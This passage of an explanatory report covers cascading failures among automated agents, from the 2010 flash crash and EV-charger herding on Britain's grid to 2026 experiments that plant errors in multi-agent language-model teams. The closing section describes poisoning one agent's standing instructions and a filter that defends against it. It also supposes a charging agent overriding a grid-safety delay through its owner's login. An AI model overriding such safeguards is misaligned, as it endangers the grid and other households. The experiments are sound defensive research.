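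They also propose using price gaps as an alarm. Menkveld describes a warning of seconds, while Yueshen suggests that investors might get three to ten minutes. The difference matters because an automatic safeguard could use a warning of a few seconds but a person could not.

#### The trader in his parents' house

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He had been spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Large orders to sell suggest that the price is about to fall, and the spoofer profits when others react. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

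According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, Sarao's offers made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market for over two hours on 6 May, ending at 2:40 p.m. in New York. It also puts the price fall during that time at 3.61 per cent and his profit that day at about $879,000. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. He forfeited almost $13 million, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

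Sarao's guilty plea shows that he broke the law, but it does not prove that he caused the crash. In their own paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) argue that it is "highly unlikely" that he did. They examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond. His orders were far from the current price, and on a range of sample days, order imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices. The researchers concede that Sarao could have helped to drive buyers away if other firms' programs watched for distant orders and stopped trading because of them, but nobody outside those firms can check whether this happened.

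Aldrich and colleagues agree with the regulators that a very large, badly executed sale in a nervous market caused the 2010 crash. They compared the crash with the afternoon of 9 August 2011, when markets were also under stress and the CME handled more messages than on any previous day. E-mini prices followed a similar path on both afternoons, except for the sudden plunge in 2010. Heavy traffic and nervous investors were therefore not enough to cause a crash. One comparison is too little to establish what else was needed, though the mutual fund's sale is the obvious candidate.

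All sides accept that a huge sale met a shortage of willing buyers and that prices recovered when buyers returned. They disagree about whether the sale would have caused a crash if arbitrage had kept working, and whether Sarao made any difference. More detailed price records are unlikely to resolve these disagreements, because researchers would still lack the rules that determined when each program stopped buying, and they can't rerun the afternoon without the mutual fund or without Sarao.

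### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity that crosses a limit. The CME's version stops all trades in the E-mini market for five seconds if the waiting orders would push the price more than 6 points at once. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during that time, and trading restarts with an auction that sets a single opening price. The pause gives buyers time to return before the next sale.

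The recovery in 2010 is the best-known evidence in favour of trading pauses. The E-mini had lost nearly 5 per cent in the three and a half minutes before the pause, and it began rising almost as soon as trading resumed. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices without knowing it. At about the same time as the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label these reports as late. The recovery started immediately afterwards. Buyers may have returned because the pause gave them time, because they could finally tell which prices were current, or both. Aldrich and colleagues treat their finding as preliminary.

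After 2010, American regulators introduced price bands for individual shares and funds. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. The SEC's research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* treats 24 August 2015 as a useful test of these and other safeguards. Share prices plunged when trading opened that day, and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts.

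Most of the halts (1,058) affected 327 exchange-traded products, which are funds and similar products that investors buy and sell like shares. Such a fund owns a basket of shares, and arbitrage normally keeps its price close to theirs. That morning, other safeguards delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares held by the funds did not start trading on time. Traders could not easily work out what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell sharply.

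This suggests that a safeguard in one market can disturb another that depends on it. It can't be the whole explanation, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq share had opened on schedule, and about 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts. Some of the halts may have prevented sales at absurd prices like those of 2010, so their number doesn't show that the rule failed. But repeated halts in the same fund suggest that a five-minute stop often left the original problem in place.

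#### Selling before the halt

Traders who expect a halt may also sell sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading in a share will stop if its price falls to $95, and the price is now $96. An owner who might need cash this afternoon has a reason to sell now, even at a poor price, and each sale pushes the price closer to $95. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a market-wide halt can lower prices and increase volatility beforehand, which makes the halt more likely.

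China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Under a new rule, a 5 per cent fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index reached 7 per cent within minutes of reopening after the first halt. On 7 January, the market closed for the day about half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Bad economic news and a weakening currency also gave people reasons to sell, so nobody can say how much of the fall the rule caused. Still, a second limit so close to the first is hard to defend, because investors came back from the halt knowing they might have only minutes to sell.

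The American pause lasted five seconds and ended with an auction, while the second Chinese limit left investors unable to sell until the next day. People have much less reason to rush to trade before a short pause. This is a reason for limits on household agents to slow activity gradually, or to add random delays as some car chargers do, rather than stop everything at a single known point. If an agent expected its cloud service to refuse all orders above a certain load, it might send its orders early and help to create that load.

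### Trading agents built on language models

The programs in the flash crash followed fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model interprets written instructions, so its behaviour is harder to predict from its owner's aims. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market for such agents. Each agent received cash, shares, some information and a written strategy, such as buying shares that seemed cheap or following recent price movements. The agents placed orders in a market that matched buyers with sellers. They kept to their assigned strategies, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. Lopez-Lira also warns that similar prompts could make agents act alike and so affect market stability.

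Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee, tested whether language models follow the crowd. Their *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) repeated an experiment first done with people. Each trader gets a private but unreliable hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The models relied mostly on their own hints and ignored the crowd more often than people had. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow the crowd.

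This result is only partly reassuring. Herding means copying others, but identical agents can also react in sync without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee gave their traders different hints, so the experiment does not test that case. Their finding about instructions is more worrying for consumer products, because many owners will tell their agents to get the best possible price.

### From traders to household agents

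No person could have reacted fast enough to stop the half-second fall before the E-mini's trading pause. Purchase approvals slow Muse and Dots down, unless the owner has approved a rule in advance, as small investors do with stop-loss orders. The household tasks most like trading are therefore those an agent has standing permission to do in a market with changing prices, such as charging a car at the cheapest hour or bidding for resale tickets.

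Similar rules can matter as much as speed. More than 250 firms were active in the E-mini during the hour of the crash, but buyers still disappeared together because many firms had sensible reasons to stop at about the same point. Having several agent companies may therefore help less than it seems if they all adopt the same safety advice. A shared false signal can have a similar effect. In 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a report of explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly crashed.

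Buyers could disappear from an online ticket market in the same way. Suppose 500 people's agents are bidding for resale concert tickets, and each will stop bidding if prices fall by 20 per cent in an hour, in case the concert has been cancelled. If a few sellers cut their prices sharply, all 500 agents may stop at once, leaving people who need to sell before the evening with no buyers. Groceries are much less vulnerable because shops set the price of milk themselves and households do not resell it, as the fast traders did with contracts.

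Exchanges have powers that no company has over the market for consumer agents. The CME could stop all E-mini trading, whichever firms were involved. Meta can pause Muse, and OpenAI can pause Dots, but neither can pause the other's agents. The stock exchanges could also cancel more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, because a trade is only a record of who owns what. Some mistakes by consumer agents can be reversed too, as when a shop refunds an order, but nobody can undo a night without heating. Cancelling a hotel booking by mistake may leave a traveller with nowhere to sleep if someone else has taken the room.

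Investigators would also have a harder task. In 2010, one exchange's log held all the E-mini's trades, with an account number for each buyer and seller, yet researchers still disagree about the cause. After a failure among household agents, investigators would need records from several companies, whose clocks might differ. With a difference of just one second, the combined records could show the E-mini's final half-second fall happening after the pause it triggered.

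## Program analysis and simulation: from one home to the power grid

Researchers can study possible failures without waiting for one to happen and reconstructing it from logs. They can examine a program's rules to find out what it could do (program analysis), or simulate a whole system and introduce a fault. Both methods let them study events that would be too dangerous to test on a real town. The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, from how fast a heater warms a room to how soon a power station disconnects itself.

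### Three good rules and an open window

Many smart homes run on trigger-action rules, which link an event in one device or online service to an action in another. An example is "if the temperature passes 26 degrees, open the window". IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", is a popular service for writing and sharing these rules, known as applets or recipes. *If this then what*, from the British security research centre CREST, cites IFTTT's estimate that over 54 million applets are available.

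Two rules that work well separately can cause problems together because they share data. For example, one rule may set the house to "away" when the owner's phone leaves, and another may lock every door when the house is "away", even if a guest is still in the garden. Rules can also affect each other through heat, light or sound, without exchanging data. A lamp that comes on at dusk may be bright enough to trigger a rule that opens the blinds at sunrise, and a robot vacuum cleaner may be loud enough to trigger a rule that detects burglars by sound.

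Suppose a home has these three rules:

1. At 4 p.m., switch on the electric heater in the living room, so that the room is warm when the owner gets home at six.
2. If the living room passes 26 degrees, open the window.
3. If a window opens, pause the burglar alarm, so that it doesn't go off whenever someone airs the room.

On a typical winter day, the room is at 16 degrees when the heater comes on at four. It warms by 3 degrees an hour and reaches 22 by six o'clock. On a sunny afternoon in March, the room is already at 22 degrees at four. It passes 26 at about 5:20, the window opens and the alarm pauses, leaving the empty house open for forty minutes even though every device worked as the owner had set it up.

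A checking program can look for such chains by drawing an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first rule's action could trigger the second. It then searches for a path to a state the owner wants to avoid, such as an open window in an empty house with the alarm off. The arrow from the window rule to the alarm rule is easy to find because both rules refer to the window. The arrow from the heater rule to the window rule is harder to find because the heater rule doesn't refer to temperature. The program needs information about which devices warm a room and by how much, since even a lamp warms it slightly. It would miss this chain if it left out physical effects, but if it included every slight effect, it could produce so many warnings that people stop reading them.

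Once someone has found the chain, it is easy to break. The owner could make the window rule apply only when somebody is at home.

### What the checkers found

Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), analysed 19,323 IFTTT recipes by tracing where information came from and where it went. They flagged a recipe as potentially unsafe if it could reveal private information to more people, or if it let a less trusted source control something more trusted. Of the recipes analysed, 49.9 per cent met at least one of these criteria. One flagged recipe changes a phone's wallpaper whenever a new photo appears in a Reddit forum, which lets strangers choose the picture. This could embarrass the phone's owner, but it is much less serious than letting a stranger unlock a door.

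Three years later, some of the same researchers studied rules that people had actually installed. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) analysed 732 applets belonging to 28 people and asked the owners about them. Significantly fewer applets posed a realistic risk to their users than the earlier work had suggested, and the owners were mostly unconcerned, even after the researchers explained the possible harm. However, many applets monitored other people, such as family members, a problem the earlier method had not been looking for.

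The difference between the two studies comes largely from context. A rule that posts every new photo to a public page is a serious leak if the photos show someone's children, but not if they show a café's daily menu. The later study is therefore a better guide to actual harm, although 28 people is a small sample.

Both studies were mainly about information passing through individual rules, so their results do not show how often rules combine badly. People in the later study had an average of 26 applets each, which gives 650 possible ways for one rule to trigger another and 15,600 possible chains of three. Nearly all of these would be impossible or harmless, but few owners would check them by hand. Even a genuine conflict may never cause harm. A checker would flag the open-window chain in every home that had those three rules, but a burglary would happen only if a burglar came on a warm afternoon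 when the house was empty.

### When a language model runs the home

A checker can work through hundreds of pairs of rules because the rules are written down and do the same thing every time. A home controller built on a language model may have no such list. The owner asks it to keep the house comfortable without wasting money, and the model decides what to do each time it receives new readings. This could prevent some accidents. In the open-window example, the model might leave the window shut because nobody is home, even without a rule for that case. But it might not make the same decision again if the owner phrases the request differently or adds a new device.

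For routine jobs, the model could turn the owner's request into fixed rules, and a checker could examine the rules before they take effect. For everything else, a simple program between the model and the devices could block any command that breaks the owner's limits. Muse's Sentinel already checks sensitive actions in a similar way. In a home, the check would also need to account for the state of the house, because opening a window is safe only at some times.

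A home may also have several controllers. Suppose a personal agent tries to keep the thermostat at 21 degrees, while the electricity supplier's program sets it to 18 during expensive hours. Each checks the setting every five minutes and changes it back. Together they send 24 commands an hour, and the room stays at 19 or 20 degrees, so the owner may never notice. If the same thing happened in a million homes, the thermostat maker's server would receive about 6,700 commands a second. This could overload the server, which other customers also depend on.

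The thermostat itself could prevent this by refusing a fourth change within an hour unless somebody turns the dial by hand. This limit would act as a small circuit breaker whatever kind of program sent the commands.

### How a cheap hour synchronises homes

Household devices normally use electricity at different times. If 100 homes each need their heating on for 20 minutes of every hour, about 33 heaters are running at any moment. If electricity is expensive from five to six o'clock and every home's agent turns the heating off for that hour, all the houses cool down, and at six all 100 heaters start. Their demand is three times its usual level until the houses warm up and the heaters drift out of step.

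Home batteries can have an even larger effect for their size. A battery that switches from supplying 5 kilowatts during the expensive hour to drawing 5 kilowatts to recharge raises demand on the grid by 10 kilowatts.

Electric cars cause the most concern because they use a lot of power and their charging can usually be delayed. Smart charging delays it until electricity is cheap, as Samende and colleagues (2025) explain in *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*. This relieves the grid in the early evening but can shift the charging of many cars to the same later hour. Engineers often call this "herding", although the cars react at the same time without copying one another.

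This is already happening on a small scale. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Claire Rowland of the British research organisation Energy Systems Catapult describes smart-meter data from groups of homes that all have electric cars. The homes' overnight demand reached about four times their early-evening peak, with a noticeable spike at half past midnight, probably because a cheap rate began then. People typically charge at home only two or three times a week, so the peak could be higher still if many more of them plugged in on the same night, such as before a holiday weekend.

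In a review commissioned by the energy regulator Ofgem, Keith Bell, an electrical engineer at the University of Strathclyde, notes that price-driven switching by smart devices already appears in records of the national grid's frequency (*Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, 2026). He adds that the changes are not yet large enough to require much extra reserve. These observations show that synchronisation is real, but estimating the effect of many more devices requires a simulation or calculation.

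### Why the grid must balance every second

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second, because the wires store almost no energy. The grid can't make demand wait the way an overloaded server can make requests wait. In Britain, the current alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz), in step with the large spinning generators. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators give up some of their energy of motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. This stored energy is called inertia, and it gives other equipment a little time to respond.

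The initial speed of the fall is approximately

fall in Hz per second = (50 × missing power) / (2 × stored energy)

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, plans for a sudden loss of up to 1,800 megawatts (MW) from a single failure. If the remaining machines store 90,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, a loss of that size makes the frequency fall by 0.5 Hz a second. NESO wants to stay within that rate because a faster fall can cause safety equipment to disconnect small generators, which would make the shortage worse. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) adds 12,000 megawatt-seconds for the stored energy lost with the failed unit, and proposes a minimum of 102,000. The existing minimum was 120,000, and NESO estimated that lowering it would save £96 million a year.

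Batteries and other fast reserves then act to stop the fall. If the frequency still drops to about 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment starts to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. This happened on 9 August 2019, when a network fault caused two large power sources to disconnect. Over a million customers lost power. More than 500 rail services were disrupted, according to the Ofgem account quoted in Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022). According to the same account, some of the affected services had problems with their own safety systems or backup power, so a short interruption on the grid caused longer disruption elsewhere.

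### The case of 300,000 chargers

A typical home charger draws 7 kilowatts. If 300,000 of them responded to the same low price, they would eventually add 2,100 MW, or 2.1 gigawatts (GW), however they started. The danger to the national grid depends on how quickly they add it:

| When the chargers start | Extra demand each second | Extra demand after ten seconds | Time until demand has risen by 1,800 MW |
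|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | All of it in the first second | 2,100 MW | Immediate |
| At random over ten minutes | 3.5 MW | 35 MW | 8 minutes 34 seconds |
| At random over thirty minutes | 1.2 MW | 12 MW | 25 minutes 43 seconds |

An unexpected rise in demand upsets the balance just as an equal loss of supply does. If all the chargers started at once, the shortage would be 300 MW larger than the biggest sudden loss Britain's grid is run to withstand. The frequency would begin to fall at 0.51 Hz a second at the proposed minimum inertia, just over the limit, and at 0.44 Hz a second at the older minimum. In either case, it could drop from 50 to 49.2 Hz in under two seconds if nothing else responded. If the starts were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by only 7 MW in two seconds, which the grid could easily follow.

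The simultaneous start would not necessarily cause a blackout. NESO generally secures about 2,000 MW of fast response, and it can bring in extra supply before a surge that happens at the same time every night. An unexpected surge would be more dangerous. Sygensys lists several possible causes of one, including an accidental price change and a software error at a company that controls many chargers.

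The calculation also assumes that 300,000 cars are plugged in, need charging and can draw full power. If owners charge two or three times a week, spread evenly across the nights, between 700,000 and about a million cars would have to follow the same signal. That is plausible within a decade. Sygensys cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in Britain by 2035, and calculates that 2 per cent of their chargers starting together would add 1.7 to 3.6 GW of demand. Sygensys develops technology for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to it, but the arithmetic is correct. National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), a later report from the same project, cites a forecast that smart charging will provide more than 10 GW of controllable demand in the 2030s.

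NESO's estimates of blackout risk may not reflect this growth. NESO expects the grid frequency to fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years, but Bell lists sudden price-driven changes in demand among the risks that this estimate leaves out, and recommends that the industry investigate them. NESO will not publish a new edition of its risk report for 2026, because Ofgem's *NETS SQSS Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026* suspended the requirement to produce one.

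### Britain's random delay

Britain already requires home and workplace chargers to avoid starting together. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait for a new random time of up to ten minutes whenever it is about to start charging or change the charging rate. The charger must also be able to wait for up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely, so the load can be spread further as the number of cars grows.

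The delay covers reductions as well as increases, because 300,000 chargers stopping together would leave the grid with 2.1 GW too much supply. It does not apply if someone has overridden it, if another system has already added an equivalent delay, or if the charger is providing a fast-response service to the grid. The last exception is needed because a charger that waited ten minutes would be too late to help stop a fall in frequency.

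The rules apply to new chargers sold from 30 June 2022, with exceptions such as rapid and public chargers. According to the UK government's *Regulations* guidance, chargers must also come with default charging hours outside the peak, which owners can change. Without the delay, millions of owners who accepted the same default hours would create a new peak. The guidance also requires chargers to keep charging if they lose their network connection, which is a form of local fallback.

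Random delays are cheap, and they work without the chargers having to communicate with one another. They have several limits, though:

- **They do not reduce the final load.** The district transformer from the first section could supply 100 cars. If 200 cars start at random over ten minutes, it will be overloaded after about five.
- **A large enough fleet still causes a steep rise.** Three million chargers starting over ten minutes would add 35 MW a second, or 2.1 GW every minute. Sygensys warns of rapid rises of several gigawatts even with random delays.
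- **A minority can undo much of the benefit.** If one in ten of those three million chargers skips the delay, the 300,000 that skip it still produce the original 2.1 GW jump.
- **The delays have to be independent.** If a faulty update made every charger pick the same "random" number, they would all start together a few minutes late. A mistaken remote command that set the maximum delay to zero would have a similar effect.

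Personal agents could make the third of these problems more likely. Owners are allowed to cancel the delay, so an agent with an owner's login might be able to cancel it too. If told to charge the car as cheaply as possible, the agent could cancel the delay to gain a few extra minutes of a cheap half-hour, saving the household a few pence. Makers could prevent this by requiring the owner to press a button on the charger, so that owners could still override the delay but programs with their password could not.

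Other household devices could cause the same problem. In December 2025, the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) published draft rules that would require certain electric heating systems and home batteries to use random delays of up to ten minutes where there is a risk of herding. They would apply from the end of 2027. The ten-minute limit would cover the combined delay from the energy company and the device.

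Britain is also planning to license the companies that control these devices, partly to keep the grid stable, according to Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* consultation. The UK government's *Large load controllers* describes separate duties that would apply to any company able to control at least 300 MW of household appliances, equivalent to about 43,000 chargers at 7 kW each. A threshold makes sense for limiting the damage one company could do, but it works less well when devices from different companies respond to the same price. Seven companies with 299 MW each would all fall below the threshold, and together they could add almost 2.1 GW of demand in one step.

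### Hijacked devices and the grid's defences

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker who had taken over many internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and similar devices. They found that using these devices to change demand suddenly could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. In a model of the Polish grid, a 1 per cent rise in demand caused 263 power lines to fail and affected 86 per cent of the load. In a model of the western American grid, a 30 per cent rise caused every generator to disconnect.

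A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that these results were too pessimistic because the simulations had left out important protections. The three researchers modelled a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, whereas the earlier simulations of generators had used models with at most nine.

Their model also included the timing of the grid's protective equipment. An overloaded line does not disconnect immediately, so power can shift to other routes or operators can act first. When the frequency falls, automatic equipment cuts off selected customers before generators have to disconnect to avoid damage. A simulation that leaves out this step can predict a total collapse where a real grid would have a limited power cut.

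In the new simulations, a sudden 1 per cent rise in demand did not disconnect any generators, lines or customers. After a 10 per cent rise, the grid cut off some customers, which prevented a cascade of line failures. After a 30 per cent rise, the grid cut off customers and split into separate parts, but most of it kept working. A 30 per cent fall in demand pushed the frequency up until a quarter of the generation disconnected, and the frequency then returned almost to normal. In the most powerful simulated attacks, the attacker controlled more than 8 million air conditioners.

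The reply is more convincing about how a large grid behaves, because its model is much bigger and includes the protections that real grids have. Sudden changes in demand can still cause harm, however. Huang and colleagues count a limited, deliberate power cut as a success, because restoring a grid after a total blackout can take days, but many of the people who lose power may own none of the devices that caused the cut. Such an event could meet the first two parts of the test for a systemic failure without the grid collapsing. If the devices belonged to many different companies, it might meet the third part too.

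Their results also rest on assumptions that may not hold everywhere:

- **The grid starts in good condition.** The model assumes that it can lose any one component safely. Some real blackouts began when a protective device had the wrong settings, so that a second component failed with the first.
- **The extra demand is spread evenly.** A popular agent or charger might instead be concentrated in wealthy suburbs, where it could overload local equipment long before it affected the national frequency.
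- **Cutting off customers helps.** Bell asks whether Britain's automatic disconnections would still work well on a grid with many small generators. Disconnecting a neighbourhood full of solar panels on a sunny day may remove more supply than demand.

The physical effect on the grid is the same whether an attacker, a faulty update or a low price turns the devices on. But an attacker could choose the worst moment, while an accident would usually happen at a less dangerous time. The timing risk from price signals is somewhere in between, because nobody intends harm but low prices often coincide with plenty of wind and solar power, when fewer conventional generators are running and the grid may have less inertia.

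### Household agents that trade electricity

In the charger example, the devices only respond to the price. If their agents also buy and sell electricity, their decisions can change the price. In a study for the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius and colleagues describe how this could lead to a feedback loop in a future smart grid. Some homes would leave the trading to a company that manages electricity for many customers, while others would have their own AI agents trade on an open market.

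The scenario begins with a minor piece of news, such as a forecast that changes expectations about renewable energy. Several trading agents treat it as a reason to buy, and the price of electricity rises slightly. Other agents and human traders buy because the price is rising. Trade publications then report the increase, and agents that read the news take this as another reason to buy. The price moves further from the cost of production until something breaks the loop, such as a power station failure or a wave of selling, and then it may crash.

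For this to happen, agents would have to turn news and forecasts into trading decisions, place orders without asking anyone, and adjust their strategies according to past results. Darius and colleagues cite research showing that trading programs already have these abilities, and evidence that people in energy markets followed one another during past crises, including the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. These findings make the herding plausible, but they are not evidence about household agents.

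Darius and colleagues add a second loop, in which competing pricing programs learn that a rival will match any price increase, so prices could stay high without any agreement between the companies. They suggest this could reinforce the herding, because each increase would look like the start of a trend. In one simulation they cite, competing providers of car charging showed moderate signs of this pricing behaviour. Agents with different strategies could slow the rise by selling when prices looked too high, or make things worse by using small purchases to create a false trend and profit from the agents that followed it.

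The scenario is a written description without a simulation of the whole process, so it does not estimate how likely or how large a price spike would be. Darius and colleagues argue that even a short period of imitation could be harmful, but they do not claim that mature trading agents would follow prices blindly forever.

Such bubbles should also be limited because a household that buys electricity for six o'clock has to use, store or resell it by then, whereas a trader can hold a share for years. With a 10-kilowatt-hour battery, an agent can store perhaps a day's supply, so it can't keep buying for long. The greater danger to the grid would be the agents' response to the high price. If a false price spike led a million homes to empty their batteries in the same minute, the surplus could upset the balance just as a surge in charging would.

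A simpler feedback loop can form without news or speculation. Suppose 300,000 car-charging agents each choose between two night-time hours, A and B, and the busier hour always costs more. If every agent picks the hour that was cheaper the night before, all the cars charge in hour A one night and hour B the next. Each night, charging peaks at 2.1 GW in the hour the agents expected to be cheap.

Now suppose that only a third of the agents in the more expensive hour switch each night. Before long, one hour has 180,000 cars and the other has 120,000, and the two hours swap places every night. Although the agents are no better at predicting prices, they no longer all move at once, so the nightly change in each hour falls to 60,000 cars, or 0.42 GW, a fifth of what it was.

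This example assumes a fixed switching rule, no communication between the agents and no change in their owners' instructions. An agent built on a language model might work out that the cheap hour keeps moving and try to switch before the others do. If all the agents used the same model and the same price history, they might all reach that conclusion on the same night.

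## Laboratory experiments with groups of AI agents

The charging agents in the last example followed a fixed rule, so simple arithmetic was enough to predict their behaviour. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a group of language-model agents that way, so researchers have to run the agents and observe them. In 2026 several teams did this under controlled conditions, mostly with groups of two to fifty agents. Some teams introduced an error and recorded how far it spread. Others assigned each agent to a different person and had the agents share a resource too scarce to meet everyone's needs.

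### One error in six teams

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. The error was a believable but outdated notice that a data source had moved, which the researchers wrote into one agent's standing instructions. They counted the agents whose work repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out any that explicitly rejected it. The error reached the whole team in five frameworks and an average of 89.2 per cent of the agents in the sixth. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop it from spreading.

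In the two frameworks that route all messages through a manager, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began with the manager reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other, because the error could spread only if the manager accepted it.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an adoption formula. Let s be the chance that an agent currently accepts the error, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the chances for the agents whose messages it reads. The chance that it accepts the error in the next round is

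(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

Here β is the chance that one message from a mistaken agent persuades the agent that reads it, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error, whether through checking, self-correction or forgetting. Suppose β is 0.3, δ is 0.1, and an agent with a 20 per cent chance of accepting the error reads messages from two agents that certainly accept it. The chance that at least one of them persuades it is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. After one round, its chance of accepting the error rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.51, or about 59 per cent. With three such neighbours, the figure would be 71 per cent. Unlike in the Watts threshold model, extra contacts can never protect an agent here.

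While few agents have accepted the error, it tends to grow if

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how strongly the agents' messages feed back into one another. If everyone reads everyone else, ρ is one less than the number of agents. In a group of five with a β of 0.05, the error grows unless agents drop it at a rate of at least 0.2 per round. The ratio βρ/δ plays the same role as the branching number R, because it compares how fast an error reaches new agents with how fast they recover.

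The researchers fitted the formula using groups of five agents and estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025, so almost any contact would be enough for growth. But the agents were passing on a meaningless codeword, which they had no reason to reject. The growth condition also fails for a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent. This makes ρ zero, so the condition predicts no growth, but the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents in such a chain. Xie and colleagues call the ratio a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor.

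How the error entered also seems to have mattered. When the researchers inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted almost none of the final results in nearly all settings, although the rate reached 46.7 per cent for one framework on multi-step maths problems. These tests counted corrupted results instead of mistaken agents, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that an error in an agent's own instructions is much more dangerous than a false message from another agent. In a consumer product, the equivalent would be a faulty update to the instructions that every user's agent shares.

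### A filter between the agents

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, along with the evidence. It either passes on the remaining claims with a warning label or holds them for a check against outside information, depending on how strict the operator wants to be. If the sender keeps repeating a false claim, a circuit breaker removes the claim from the message after a set number of attempts.

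The researchers tested the filter on three frameworks with planted false messages, including some worded to sound authoritative. They compared it with asking each agent to review its own messages. The token counts below are averages for results that were both usable and free of the error. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Method | Final results free of the error | Tokens | Time |
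|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Filter, fast setting | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Filter, balanced setting | 93% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Filter, strict setting | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The fast setting provides most of the benefit. The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens to protect another 5 per cent of the results. Blocking false claims was essential. When the researchers had the filter identify them without blocking them, only 3.1 per cent of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no filter.

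The filter may delay errors more than it stops them. In one manager-led team, the fast setting cut the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of mistaken agents at the end fell from 80 to 18 per cent. But the estimated δ was zero, so the growth condition still held, and the error might have spread further in a longer conversation. Personal agents may run for months, which could give an error more time to spread.

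### When a chain weakens an error

In other experiments, groups of agents reduced errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, using the models GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. The first agent in each chain wrote about one of ten topics. Each later agent received the original request and all earlier answers, and wrote a new version. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each answer for unsupported content from 0 (best) to 1.

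In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The researchers tracked claims from one agent to the next and found that 54.6 per cent of the transitions corrected or weakened a false claim and 7.3 per cent made one worse. In another 15.2 per cent, an agent deleted a claim or "corrected" one that had been true, which helps explain why factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 even as unsupported content declined. Answers about photosynthesis and DNA had the least unsupported content, and those about black holes and the Roman Empire had the most.

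The order of the models may explain much of this improvement. Llama-3-70B's average score matches the average for the third agent in a chain to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for the first agent equally closely. This suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went last. If so, the experiment can't separate the benefit of passing an answer along from the benefit of finishing with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims.

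#### Predicting the group from its members

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use measurements of each agent to predict how a group would react to an error. They ran the same question twice, with and without a planted error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. Their model combines these individual responses along the routes that messages take between agents.

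A simplified version uses one number per agent. An agent with a response of 0.5 passes on half the change it receives. Three agents in a row with responses of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 pass on 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 48 per cent, of the original error. The chain weakens the error even though the last agent amplifies it. If two agents receive the same error and each passes on 60 per cent of it to a third agent that takes in both messages in full, the third receives 120 per cent of the original. A group can therefore amplify an error that every member weakens, if several members pass it to the same agent.

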